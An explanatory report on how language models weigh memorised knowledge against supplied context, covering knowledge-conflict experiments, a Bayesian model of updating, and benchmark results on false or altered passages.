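# How language models choose between what they remember and what they are shown

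## Two sources of knowledge and the choice between them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question from the facts it absorbed in training or from the text that comes with the question. The two sources usually agree, but they can conflict. For example, a model may have learned in training that Paris is in France, and a user may paste in a passage containing the sentence "Paris is in England" and then ask where Paris is. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces its experiments with this example. The right answer depends on what the user needs, which is "England" if they want a report of the passage and "France" if they are booking a train.

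Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict. According to the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the idea comes from work on question-answering systems and gained attention in 2021, then much more once large language models arrived.

### Memory, evidence and reasoning traces

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. Those numbers store facts from the training text, which the model can later state without being shown a document. This is called parametric knowledge, or memory. It stops growing when training ends, so it doesn't cover later events.

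Supplied evidence, or context, is any text that comes with the question, such as a document, a web page, the output of a tool like a calculator, or something the user has just asserted. Context is often supplied through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. RAG gives a model access to last week's news without retraining. Xu and colleagues point out that this also makes conflicts inevitable, because the old fact stays in the model's weights while the new one appears in the prompt. In *Conflicts in Texts*, Liu and Roth (2025) give the example of a model that has memorized Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, while the document in the prompt names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024.

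Many current models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next word, so a trace that began from memory can put the remembered answer into the context beside the documents. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had a model retry problems on which its confidence was low. They kept its earlier traces out of the new prompt so that the old derivation would not anchor the new attempt.

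### Recall, extraction, decision

Minder and colleagues argue that a model must do at least three things, in any order, to answer "France" or "England" as instructed: recall an answer from memory, extract one from the context, and decide which to output.

Any one of these can fail while the others work, and the output alone rarely shows which one did. A model that answers "England" may have had "France" available and not used it, or it may never have learned where Paris is, in which case it had nothing to choose between. Such ignorance is very unlikely for Paris but common for obscure facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models false statements about capitals, book authors and other matters, and also tested the same facts with no false statement present. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, which are tiny by present standards, could not name the right author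 for any of the books. When these models repeated a false claim about authorship, they were not showing a preference for context, because they had no memory of the right author to use instead.

Researchers can only detect a failure of decision if they test recall separately. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, did this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the questions that each model answered correctly by itself and added a context containing a wrong fact. Although the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, Qwen got only 8.2% of the questions right and Llama 12.0%. When the researchers first had the models write down what they knew as notes, and passed the notes to the answering step, the figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%. So at least Qwen had kept much of its knowledge despite the wrong context, but hadn't used it to answer.

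### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have terms for this gap. Nelson and Narens (1990), writing about how people manage their own memory, split cognition into an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta-level, which supervises it. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of decisions back down. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the example of a person trying to remember something. Monitoring is their sense of how close they are to recalling it, and control is their decision to keep searching or give up.

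A model may detect that its answer is wrong but keep it anyway, or it may withdraw right and wrong answers alike. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for these patterns in 20 language models by having each one answer questions and then keep or withdraw each answer. Eight models withdrew their wrong answers clearly more often than their right ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest difference, at 39 percentage points. Five models kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although on most of the tasks all its answers were correct.

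Cacioli interprets the keep-everything pattern as monitoring without control. This evidence alone is too weak to support that reading, because a model with no information about its errors would also keep everything. Cao and colleagues measured monitoring separately by asking nine models to rate their chances of success before and after each problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, so the models had usable information about their own reliability. But the length of their reasoning did not consistently rise or fall with the ratings.

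Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, extend the distinction to outside evidence and describe weighing a supplied answer against the model's own alternatives as a control problem. "Control" here means a system's regulation of its own answering, not human oversight of AI. In their example, a faulty calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. One question is whether the model can tell that 137 is wrong, since checking the last digit would rule out 138 but not 137. Another is whether recognizing the error affects the answer the model gives. If the trouble lies in control, a model with a better memory or more accurate reading may still choose just as badly.

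### Why no fixed rule works

Instead of deciding case by case, a model could follow a fixed rule and always trust the document or always trust its memory. Either source may be right or wrong, which gives four cases for testing these rules. The labels in the last column come from *IRB* by Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), a method for generating factual tests of RAG systems.

| Memory | Evidence | "Always trust the document" | "Always trust memory" | Label |
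|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | succeeds | succeeds | Redundant |
| right | wrong | fails | succeeds | Resilience |
| wrong | right | succeeds | fails | Augmentation |
| wrong | wrong | fails | fails | Hopeless |

A model that always chose the better source would succeed in every row except "Hopeless", where neither source is any good and the model does best to decline or look further. The two sources can agree in that row and still be wrong. Kawada and Kellis note that if 137 is also the mistake the model was likely to make, the faulty calculator may reinforce it.

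Real examples of "Augmentation" and "Resilience" are easy to find. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match still has Argentina as champion in memory, and Fouilhé and colleagues observe that a sentence in the prompt about Spain's win should normally override it. They also observe that people plant false sentences in prompts to mislead models, and a model should ignore those. The two inputs look alike because each is a sentence that contradicts memory. Xu and colleagues name outdated memory and misinformation in the context as the two main causes of conflict, and complain that the proposed remedies have contradictory goals because the remedies don't separate these causes.

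The document rule failed publicly in May 2024, when a search engine recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating one rock a day. Pham and Tran recount that the advice came from a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article, both of which the answers followed accurately.

Relying on memory alone doesn't help much. With no context, the Qwen model in Pham and Tran's tests answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly. They then ran existing answering methods on the same questions, once with a right context and once with a wrong one, and scored each method by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong answers. With Qwen, the methods that followed the context, or left the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that put memory first avoided such low scores on wrong contexts, but scored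 only 40 and 1 on right ones. The contexts were sets of linked facts from a database, with the wrong answer planted directly among them, so the gaps may be smaller with ordinary documents, but the trade-off would remain.

Do and colleagues' labels are more useful than their figures, which make "Resilience" look much easier. GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered 87.9% of the questions in that category correctly, and the older GPT-4.1 answered 68.9%. But their test counts evidence as wrong whenever the search missed the source document. The pages it fetched instead may have been useless without contradicting anything, and it is surely easier to disregard a useless page than to overrule one that gives a clear, false answer. GPT-5 even got 53.7% right in the "Hopeless" row, presumably because some of the other pages contained the answer or enough of a hint.

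A better policy would weigh each source by its chance of being right, as Bayes' rule prescribes. Without special treatment, models behave less predictably than either fixed rule would. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question or inserting unrelated text could change how often the same model relied on memory rather than context by tens of percentage points. They conclude that the balance between the two is not a stable property of a model. Any claim that a model favors context over memory should therefore include the prompt used.

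### Faithful answers and true answers

"Right" in the table means true. A lot of research instead grades answers on faithfulness, which measures only whether the answer agrees with the supplied text. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. The advice to put glue on pizza was the opposite case, since it agreed with the supplied text but was false.

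The word "hallucination" makes the confusion worse. *The Map of Misbelief* counts the answer 1998 as an "intrinsic" hallucination because it contradicts the input. *HalluLens* (2025) also defines hallucination as inconsistency with a source, either the input or the training data. So if a model repeats something from its training data that has since gone out of date, *HalluLens* counts the answer as a factual error, not a hallucination. Under these definitions, an answer can be a hallucination even if it is correct, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows what the graders compared the answers with.

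A single model can perform much better on one of the two standards than on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, scored models separately on questions they had to answer from memory and on long answers that had to stay within a given document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 from memory and 36.2 on documents, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 and 62.1. Their overall factuality scores, which average in two further tests, were nearly equal, at 52.0 and 51.3. Neither the memory test nor the document test is built around conflicts between the two sources, so a model could do well on both and still choose badly when its memory and a document disagree.

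Which standard applies depends on the request and can change from one message to the next. Minder and colleagues imagine a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument. The answer should come from the article, including its misleading claims. Then the user asks what critics would object to. The model now needs what it learned elsewhere about the issue, because the article was written to persuade. A setting fixed for the whole conversation would make one of the two answers worse. This is also why their main measure, pair accuracy, counts a success only when a model can answer the same question from either source on request.

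### Three kinds of conflict

The conflicts discussed so far are between context and memory. Xu and colleagues also distinguish conflicts between passages in the context and conflicts within a model's memory.

Any system that searches the web will routinely find passages that conflict. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts these conflicts into six types, including misinformation, differences in date and differences in perspective, and tests seven models on 5,781 samples. All seven fell short, and the models tended to favour whichever evidence came earlier.

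A model's memory conflicts with itself when the model gives different answers to the same question worded differently, mainly because its training text contained contradictory information. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that adding text to the prompt gives some control over a conflict between context and memory. It does not give the same control over a contradiction within the weights.

From here on, this report covers conflicts between context and memory, but the other kinds of conflict tend to affect the experiments too. To set up a conflict with memory, a researcher first has to establish what the model remembers, usually by asking the question without a document. If the answer changes with the wording of the question, it is unclear what the document contradicts.

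## What a rational choice would look like

To say that a model chose badly between its own answer and someone else's, a researcher needs a standard for what it should have done. One such standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Kawada and Kellis applied it to the simplest kind of evidence, a message that proposes a single answer, and then measured how far models depart from it. Their example is a faulty calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127.

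### The rational update

Before seeing any evidence, a model gives every possible answer some probability, which forms a distribution q. After reading the calculator's report, it has a new distribution, p. The rational way to get from q to p is to work out how likely the report would be if each answer were true.

Suppose the calculator is right with probability r. If the true answer were 137, the calculator would report 137 with probability r. If the true answer were 127, two things would have to go wrong. The calculator would have to fail, which has probability 1 − r, and it would have to fail by producing 137 and not some other wrong number. Call the probability of that particular mistake, given a failure, s. The report then changes the odds by the ratio of the two cases:

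odds of 137 against 127 afterwards = odds beforehand × r / ((1 − r) × s)

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the report adds log(r/(1 − r)) − log s to the log odds. The first term measures the reliability of the source. The second measures how unlikely this particular mistake would be, so the rarer the error, the stronger the evidence that the report is true. Neither term contains q, so the model's earlier opinion counts only once, in the starting odds, and doesn't affect the strength of the report.

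### The calculator in numbers

For example, suppose there are 100 possible answers, and the model gives 127 a probability of 0.6, 137 a probability of 0.2 and 138 a probability of 0.01. The calculator is right 90% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the 99 wrong answers, so s is 1/99. If the calculator reports 137, the odds of 137 against 127 are multiplied by 0.9 / (0.1 × 1/99), which is 891. The model started at 3 to 1 in favour of 127 and should end at 297 to 1 in favour of 137. The answer 137 is wrong, but giving it would be rational for a model that knew only this much about the calculator.

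A report of 138 is less convincing. The model started at 60 to 1 against 138, so the same multiplier puts it ahead by about 15 to 1. But 138 is the easier error to catch, because it fails the last-digit check. A model that had made this check would start with a much lower probability for 138, say one in 100,000, and 127 would still be ahead by 67 to 1 after the report.

Now suppose that whenever the calculator fails, it returns a number ten too high. If the true answer is 127, its only possible error is 137, so s is 1 and the multiplier drops from 891 to 9. A report of 137 now puts that answer ahead by only 3 to 1. If this calculator is right 70% of the time instead of 90%, the multiplier is 2.3 and 127 stays ahead. A 70% reliable calculator with evenly spread errors would have put 137 ahead by 77 to 1, so the rational choice depends on how a source errs as well as how often.

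Much of a model's training text came from the web, so when the model reads a web page, a popular misconception may be both in its memory and on the page. When pages on a topic are wrong, they will often repeat that misconception, so a page repeating it is weak evidence that it is true, even if pages on the topic are usually reliable.

### How much of the first answer survives

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters, in more than ten million trials. The problems came from eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, molecular biology, quantum mechanics and genetics. A program could compute the exact answer to every problem, so there was no doubt about which answers were wrong.

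The arithmetic problems gave the most detailed measurements for nine of the models. The researchers computed the probability that a model gave to the text "Answer: 137", first with no outside message in the prompt and then with one. The message might be a user's remark that their calculator showed 137, a user's statement that they believed the answer was 137, or the output of a calculator tool that the model appeared to have called. The researchers repeated this with a range of wrong values for each problem, some of which kept the correct last digit.

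The results fit a formula with one more parameter than Bayes' rule:

p(y) is proportional to q(y)^(1+a) × exp(φ(y))

Here y is any possible answer, and φ is how strongly the message pushes the model toward the answer it proposes, with φ set to zero for all other answers. The exponent 1 + a is the prior weight, which determines how much of the model's initial preference among answers remains. A weight of 1 keeps the initial odds in full, as Bayes' rule requires, and a weight of 0 removes them. Economists fit formulas of this type to human behavior. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), for example, follows Grether (1980) in giving prior odds and new evidence separate weights.

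In arithmetic, the prior weights lay between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine models discounted their initial preferences. Suppose a model initially considers one wrong answer ten times as likely as another, and is given each answer by the same source, whose errors are spread evenly. A rational model should still find the first answer ten times as convincing. At a weight of 0.4, the ratio falls to 2.5.

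We can redo the calculator example with a weight of 0.4 by raising the starting odds to the power 0.4 before applying the multiplier. For example, odds of 1 to 3 become about 0.64, and multiplying by 891 gives about 574. The table, which still uses invented numbers, gives the odds of the reported value against 127.

| Report | Odds before | Multiplier | After, weight 1 | After, weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
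| 137; calculator 90% reliable, errors spread evenly | 1 : 3 | 891 | 297 : 1 | 574 : 1 |
| 138; same calculator | 1 : 60 | 891 | 15 : 1 | 173 : 1 |
| 138; same calculator, after the last-digit check | 1 : 60,000 | 891 | 1 : 67 | 11 : 1 |
| 137; calculator 90% reliable, errors always ten too high | 1 : 3 | 9 | 3 : 1 | 6 : 1 |
| 137; calculator 70% reliable, errors always ten too high | 1 : 3 | 2.3 | 1 : 1.3 | 1.5 : 1 |

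The discount changes the answer in the third and fifth rows. The third is more worrying because the model has already done the check that shows 138 is wrong. The low starting probability reflects this, but the discount discards most of what the check found.

A multiplier as large as 891 is realistic. The median measured push on the proposed answer was between 7 and 36 on the natural log scale, depending on the model and on whether the message came from a user or a tool. Even a push of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

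### Is the discount a mistake?

A prior weight below 1 is irrational only if q was a sound belief, and there is reason to doubt that it was. Kawada and Kellis identified the wrong answer that each model gave most often to each problem. Before any message arrived, this answer had a higher probability than the correct one on 77 to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model. It makes sense for a model that is so often confident and wrong to give its first answers less weight.

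A correction for overconfidence should not depend on who sends the message, but the measured discount on the prior did. Across nine models, the weight on the prior ranged from 0.00 to 0.44 when the wrong value came from a tool, and from 0.30 to 0.85 when the same value came from a user. The weight was lower for the tool in every model. Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 of its initial preference after a user's message and none of it after a tool's. Under Bayes' rule, a more reliable source gets a larger multiplier, but the model's initial preference still counts.

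All nine models accepted wrong values more often when the user attributed them to a calculator than when the user simply asserted them, even though nothing in the prompt proved that the calculator existed. The median gap was 18 percentage points.

A larger caveat is that the models in the arithmetic tests could reply only with the answer, without showing any working, and the researchers had switched off their extended reasoning. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) let three small models reason before answering multiple-choice questions, and added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)." They sampled each model's answers hundreds of times with and without the hint. The equivalent of the prior weight was between 0.92 and 1.09, close to the rational value. Either the reasoning or the format may explain the difference. The questions had only four options,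 and Guo and colleagues estimated the weight from options to which the model already gave a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Many of the wrong values in the arithmetic tests had probabilities far below 0.1.

An experiment with coin tosses gives some support to the first explanation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models evidence about a coin, then measured how many new tosses that evidence was worth when the models revised their estimates. A rational observer would give 64 earlier tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the prompt listed them or only gave the totals. The models treated them as worth 20 to 53 new tosses when they were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarized. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 in either form. The task is quite different, but again the models came close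 to the rational weight after writing out their working.

A good prior weight isn't enough, because the push from the evidence can also be wrong. Guo and colleagues tested this with two of their models, a Qwen and a Gemma, by telling them how often the source was right. With four options and evenly spread errors, s is 1/3, so the rational shift is log[3r/(1 − r)]. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance and should have no effect, and a less accurate source should push the model away from the answer it proposes. Both models moved towards the proposed answer even when the stated accuracy was zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of that answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by only 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The dog's opinion multiplied the odds of its answer by about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma.

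### Likely errors are the dangerous ones

Kawada and Kellis drew three predictions from their formula. The first is that a model accepts a proposed answer more often if it initially gave that answer a higher probability. This held in all nine arithmetic models, where acceptance of wrong values rose steadily with their initial probability. This result is a weak test of the formula by itself, because any prior weight above zero produces the same pattern, and a rational model would show it more strongly.

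The second prediction, that the most dangerous errors are the ones the model tends to make itself, matters more in practice. To find these errors, the researchers had each model answer each arithmetic problem 48 times with no outside message, then proposed its most common wrong answer back to it. For comparison, they also proposed wrong numbers that the model had never given in those 48 attempts, matched for distance from the correct answer and for whether they kept its last digit.

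Gemma-4-31B was the best of the nine models at rejecting wrong answers in general, yet it accepted its own characteristic errors 65% of the time, compared with 6% for the matched numbers. This comparison rests on only 182 problems, because the model made few consistent errors. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted 99% of their own errors and about 65% of the matched numbers. In Qwen3-4B the gap was only 6 percentage points, because it accepted nearly everything.

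Most of the models where there was room to measure the effect were more likely to accept a characteristic error than its initial probability alone would explain. Testing a model with random wrong tool outputs will therefore make it look safer than it is. A harder test would use a tool that makes the same mistakes as the model, as another model with similar training might well do.

### The same source can help and harm

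The third prediction is that the same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one. It follows from simple bookkeeping. Let G be the model's accuracy on its own, P₊ its accuracy after the source proposes a right answer, and P₋ its accuracy after the source proposes a wrong one. With a source of reliability r, the model's accuracy is r × P₊ + (1 − r) × P₋. This exceeds G only if r is above a break-even value, which (provided right proposals help more than wrong ones) is:

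(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

In another example with invented numbers, a source is right 60% of the time. A weak model scores 20% alone, 90% when the source proposes a right answer and 10% when it proposes a wrong one, so the source raises the model's accuracy to 58%. A strong model scores 80% alone, 95% after a right proposal and 30% after a wrong one, so the same source lowers its accuracy to 69%. To improve accuracy, the source must be right more than 12.5% of the time for the weak model and more than about 77% of the time for the strong one.

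The experiments mostly tested this by comparing problems that were hard for a model with problems that were easy for the same model. The wrong proposals were near misses, one more than the true answer. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, a near miss raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. A proposal of 128 when the answer is 127 can help because it indicates roughly how large the answer is, and proposing a value also made some nearby values more likely. On problems that a model would otherwise have solved, near misses cut accuracy from 76% to 22% in one comparison and from 100% to 41% in another.

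In eight of the nine models, the break-even reliability ran from below zero on the hardest problems to 0.95 or more on easier ones. In the ninth, Qwen3-14B, it reached 0.68. A value below zero means that even a source that was always wrong would help. In five models it also rose above 1 on some problems, meaning that even correct proposals lowered accuracy. This cannot happen to a rational model that understands its source, because it could ignore the proposal and do no worse than before.

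The simple rule of always consulting a source may still be good enough in practice. When the source was right 80% of the time and otherwise produced near misses, this rule lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting the source only where it helped. Never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

### Why one trust score per source is not enough

A trust score for each source can't explain Gemma-4-31B's behavior if the score means a fixed chance of accepting whatever the source proposes. The model's acceptance rates were 65% and 6% for the same source, with only the proposed number changed.

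A better version of the score is a fixed multiplier on the odds, such as the 891 in the example. This can explain why the model chooses likely answers more often, since they start with better odds. It is also the rational rule when a source spreads its errors evenly. But it can't reproduce a prior weight below 1, which makes the same calculator move the model further when it gives the less plausible number. In the table, a weight of 0.4 turns odds of 1 to 3 into 574 to 1 for 137, an increase of about 1,700 times. For 138, it turns 1 to 60 into 173 to 1, an increase of about 10,000 times.

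A fixed multiplier also cannot explain why the order of messages matters. Suppose that two equally reliable calculators disagree, one reporting 137 and the other 127. With the multiplier of 891 for each, a rational model ends at its original odds of 3 to 1 for 127, whichever report comes first. With a weight of 0.4, the model discounts everything before each new message, including the previous message. The final odds then favor whichever answer comes last, by 70 to 1 if it is 127 and 49 to 1 if it is 137.

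Kawada and Kellis found that later messages counted for more in all nine models, though the effect was a tenth to nine tenths as large as their formula predicts. The formula also failed for repeated messages. Eight identical tool outputs influenced Llama-3.1-8B no more than one did. This is sensible, since a copy adds no information.

The weights also varied by task. Llama-3.3-70B's prior weight was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on logic puzzles, so a score fitted in one domain could be badly wrong in another.

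### How far the theory reaches

Each of these messages proposed one answer in a sentence or a line of tool output. A retrieved document may run to several pages, mention several candidate answers and give reasons for one of them. The model has to extract an answer from the document before weighing it, and the formula has no term for that step. The formula is also only approximate for answers that a message doesn't propose, because part of the push reached them too.

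The distribution q can describe a model's uncertainty about a remembered fact, such as a capital city, just as well as its uncertainty about a sum, but the figure of 0.20 to 0.65 comes from problems that called for calculation or deduction. Measuring it requires the probabilities of whole answers, which companies often don't provide for closed models. The formula describes how far a proposed answer moves a model, not whether the model could tell that the answer was wrong. In the same experiments, models often adopted answers that they had rejected when asked to check them.

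## Conflict tests with altered passages

Kawada and Kellis used calculations and puzzles, and their messages contained little more than an answer. Most experiments on context-memory conflict instead use facts the model remembers, such as who directed a film, and show it a passage that a researcher has altered to contradict them. Two early versions of this test gave nearly opposite results.

### How the test works

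Once the researcher knows what the model answers without a document, they edit or write a passage that supports a different answer and ask the question again with the passage in the prompt. The model may give the answer it remembers, the passage's answer or something else.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give the example of a question about who the US fought in World War I. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaring war on Germany, but the model still answered "Germany".

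The main score in these tests, which later studies adopted, is the memorization ratio. It is the number of remembered answers divided by the total number of remembered answers and answers taken from the passage, so it ignores all other replies. If 100 questions produce 30 remembered answers, 30 passage answers and 40 others, the ratio is 50%, although the model followed the passage only 30% of the time. Other replies were common in these tests. For example, when a passage was edited to give the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

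A low ratio can also mislead. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the lowest ratios may include facts the model never knew. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage in view, so it may have read those answers in the passage rather than remembered them. An answer of "Germany" after the edit must come from memory, but a model that answers "Taiwan" may never have known the original answer.

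Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, checked models' memory more strictly. They asked each model for an answer and supporting background without showing it a document, then gave it that background as evidence and asked again. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about facts in the Wikidata database, models changed 2 to 17% of their answers when shown their own background. The researchers dropped those questions, along with any whose passages didn't clearly support the intended answer. For ChatGPT, 7,947 questions remained.

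### From stubborn to receptive

The 2021 experiments mostly used T5, a Google language model that the researchers had trained further to answer questions from retrieved passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes the result as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time, but results varied widely. In one set of tests, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training data and 27.1% on new questions with familiar answers, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not appeared in that training. The ratio also grew with model size, rising on familiar material from under 15% in the smallest T5 to at least 50% in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

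Xie and colleagues tested eight newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first used the same kind of word swap, producing sentences like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C., even though the prompt told it to use the evidence. The researchers then had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cited the French government's website and mentioned a royal palace.

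With two such passages in the prompt, six of the same eight models now followed them at least 95% of the time on PopQA, excluding "uncertain" replies. ChatGPT's rate was 96%, which matches the figure Jeripity Venkata compares with the earlier 47%. GPT-4 followed the passages 91% of the time and Google's PaLM2 84%.

Xie and colleagues attribute the change to coherence. Swapping a name leaves clues to the old answer, such as the Washington Monument, that a freshly written passage doesn't contain. This explanation has good support, since the comparison used the same models throughout. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that all 31 of their models followed the text more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) replaced a one-line false statement. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

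But besides coherence, a fresh passage can differ from an edited one by repeating the claim, giving reasons and citing authorities. Repetition alone has a large effect. In every Pythia model that Fouilhé and colleagues tried, stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the rate at which the model followed the passage to between 85 and 97%. Length has a less consistent effect. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated plant biology raised the rate from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it by 39 points in a Ministral model. Supporting detail also seems to make models more likely to follow a passage. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage for each answer, it chose the false answer 57% of the time. Cutting the false passage down to its bare answer reduced this to 19%.

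### How false the passage is

A model that ignores every document gets a perfect score on a test that uses only false passages. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore also tested cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. They used 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, sports records and place names, and altered the documents by varying amounts. They multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed a name such as Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

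When a model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's false answer 61% of the time, GPT-3.5 63%, and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, Claude Opus and GPT-4o both gave its answer 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore better than GPT-4o at telling correct documents from false ones, which the false-document results alone could not have shown.

Models were less likely to accept altered values that were further from the truth. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the true figure in the source was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models were also more likely to accept the document's answer if they had given their own answer a low probability. Both patterns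 fit Kawada and Kellis's finding that a model accepts a proposed answer more often when it already gave that answer a higher probability.

### Losing knowledge without a conflict

A model may also stop using its memory even when the passage doesn't contradict that memory. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested six models on facts that each had already recalled correctly. In one test they added only irrelevant documents, told the models to combine the information with their own knowledge, and included "unknown" as an answer option.

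On questions derived from PopQA, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 55% and Qwen2-7B 81%. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, was the exception at 6%. So the other models often failed to use facts they had just shown they knew, even though nothing in the prompt contradicted those facts.

Even useful context could keep a model from using what it remembered. To answer a question about the shape of the planet where "Z-man" was born, a model must combine a supplied fact (Z-man was born on Earth) with a remembered one (Earth is a sphere). On similar questions about biology, adding the supplied fact increased GPT-4o's "unknown" replies from 36% to 60%. The researchers read 200 cases in which Llama-3.1-70B had answered correctly until they added such context. In 93.5% of them, it relied on the context and the answer options, and even reported having too little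 information.

When given contradictory documents and the same instruction, most models gave the remembered answer in fewer than 10% of cases. The contradiction may explain only part of this result, since an irrelevant document also made remembered answers less common. A conflict test should therefore include an irrelevant passage for comparison. Irrelevant text doesn't always have this effect, however. In many of the Qwen3 and Ministral models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, unrelated prose placed after a false statement made the remembered answer more likely.

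### Committing to an answer first

Jeripity Venkata argues that the early studies only seemed to disagree, because researchers were comparing different situations, or "regimes". In the first regime, the model is given a document and answers. In the second, the prompt also includes the model's own answer, so the conflict between the two is explicit. The next section covers the third regime, in which the task names the source to use.

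Jeripity Venkata tested the first two by taking 450 PopQA questions and writing one false sentence for each, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). Each of five models received the sentence alone, then with a reminder of its earlier answer ("You said...") in the same message, and finally in a conversation with that answer as its previous turn. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last two columns split the conversation results by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

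| Model | Sentence alone | "You said..." | Own earlier turn | Own turn, obscure facts | Own turn, famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

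Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 14 percentage points less often when their own answer was already in the conversation. A reminder from the user had less effect on Claude and almost none on GPT-5.5. DeepSeek showed the largest drop, but about a quarter of its replies in the conversation gave neither the false answer nor the remembered one, so the drop was not simply a return to the remembered answer.

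Prior commitment may not be the only cause. The conversation prompt introduced the false sentence with the words "New source disagrees", which appeared in neither of the other prompts. A model may take these words as a request to judge between two claims. To separate the effects, a researcher would need a prompt that included only the earlier answer or only the announcement of disagreement.

In Bayesian terms, a model's earlier answer shouldn't affect its later one, because it repeats what the model already remembers and adds no evidence. If the drop does come from commitment, these models gave their memory more weight just because they had stated it.

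### Famous facts

The popularity effect is clearest in the last two columns of the table. When their own answer was in view, four of the five models were 21 to 31 points less likely to give up a famous fact than an obscure one. Jeripity Venkata measured this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of following the sentence change with the logarithm of the page's monthly views. The coefficients ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, meaning that models followed the sentence less often when the subject was more popular.

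Each unit on this scale is about 2.7 times as many views and lowers the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40%. Claude's coefficient was −0.39, so ten times as many views would cut its odds by about 59%. If Claude followed the false sentence 95% of the time for an obscure film, that rate would fall to about 89% for a film with ten times the views and 76% for one with a hundred times. Gemini's coefficient is the steepest but also the least certain, and its rates in the table barely change.

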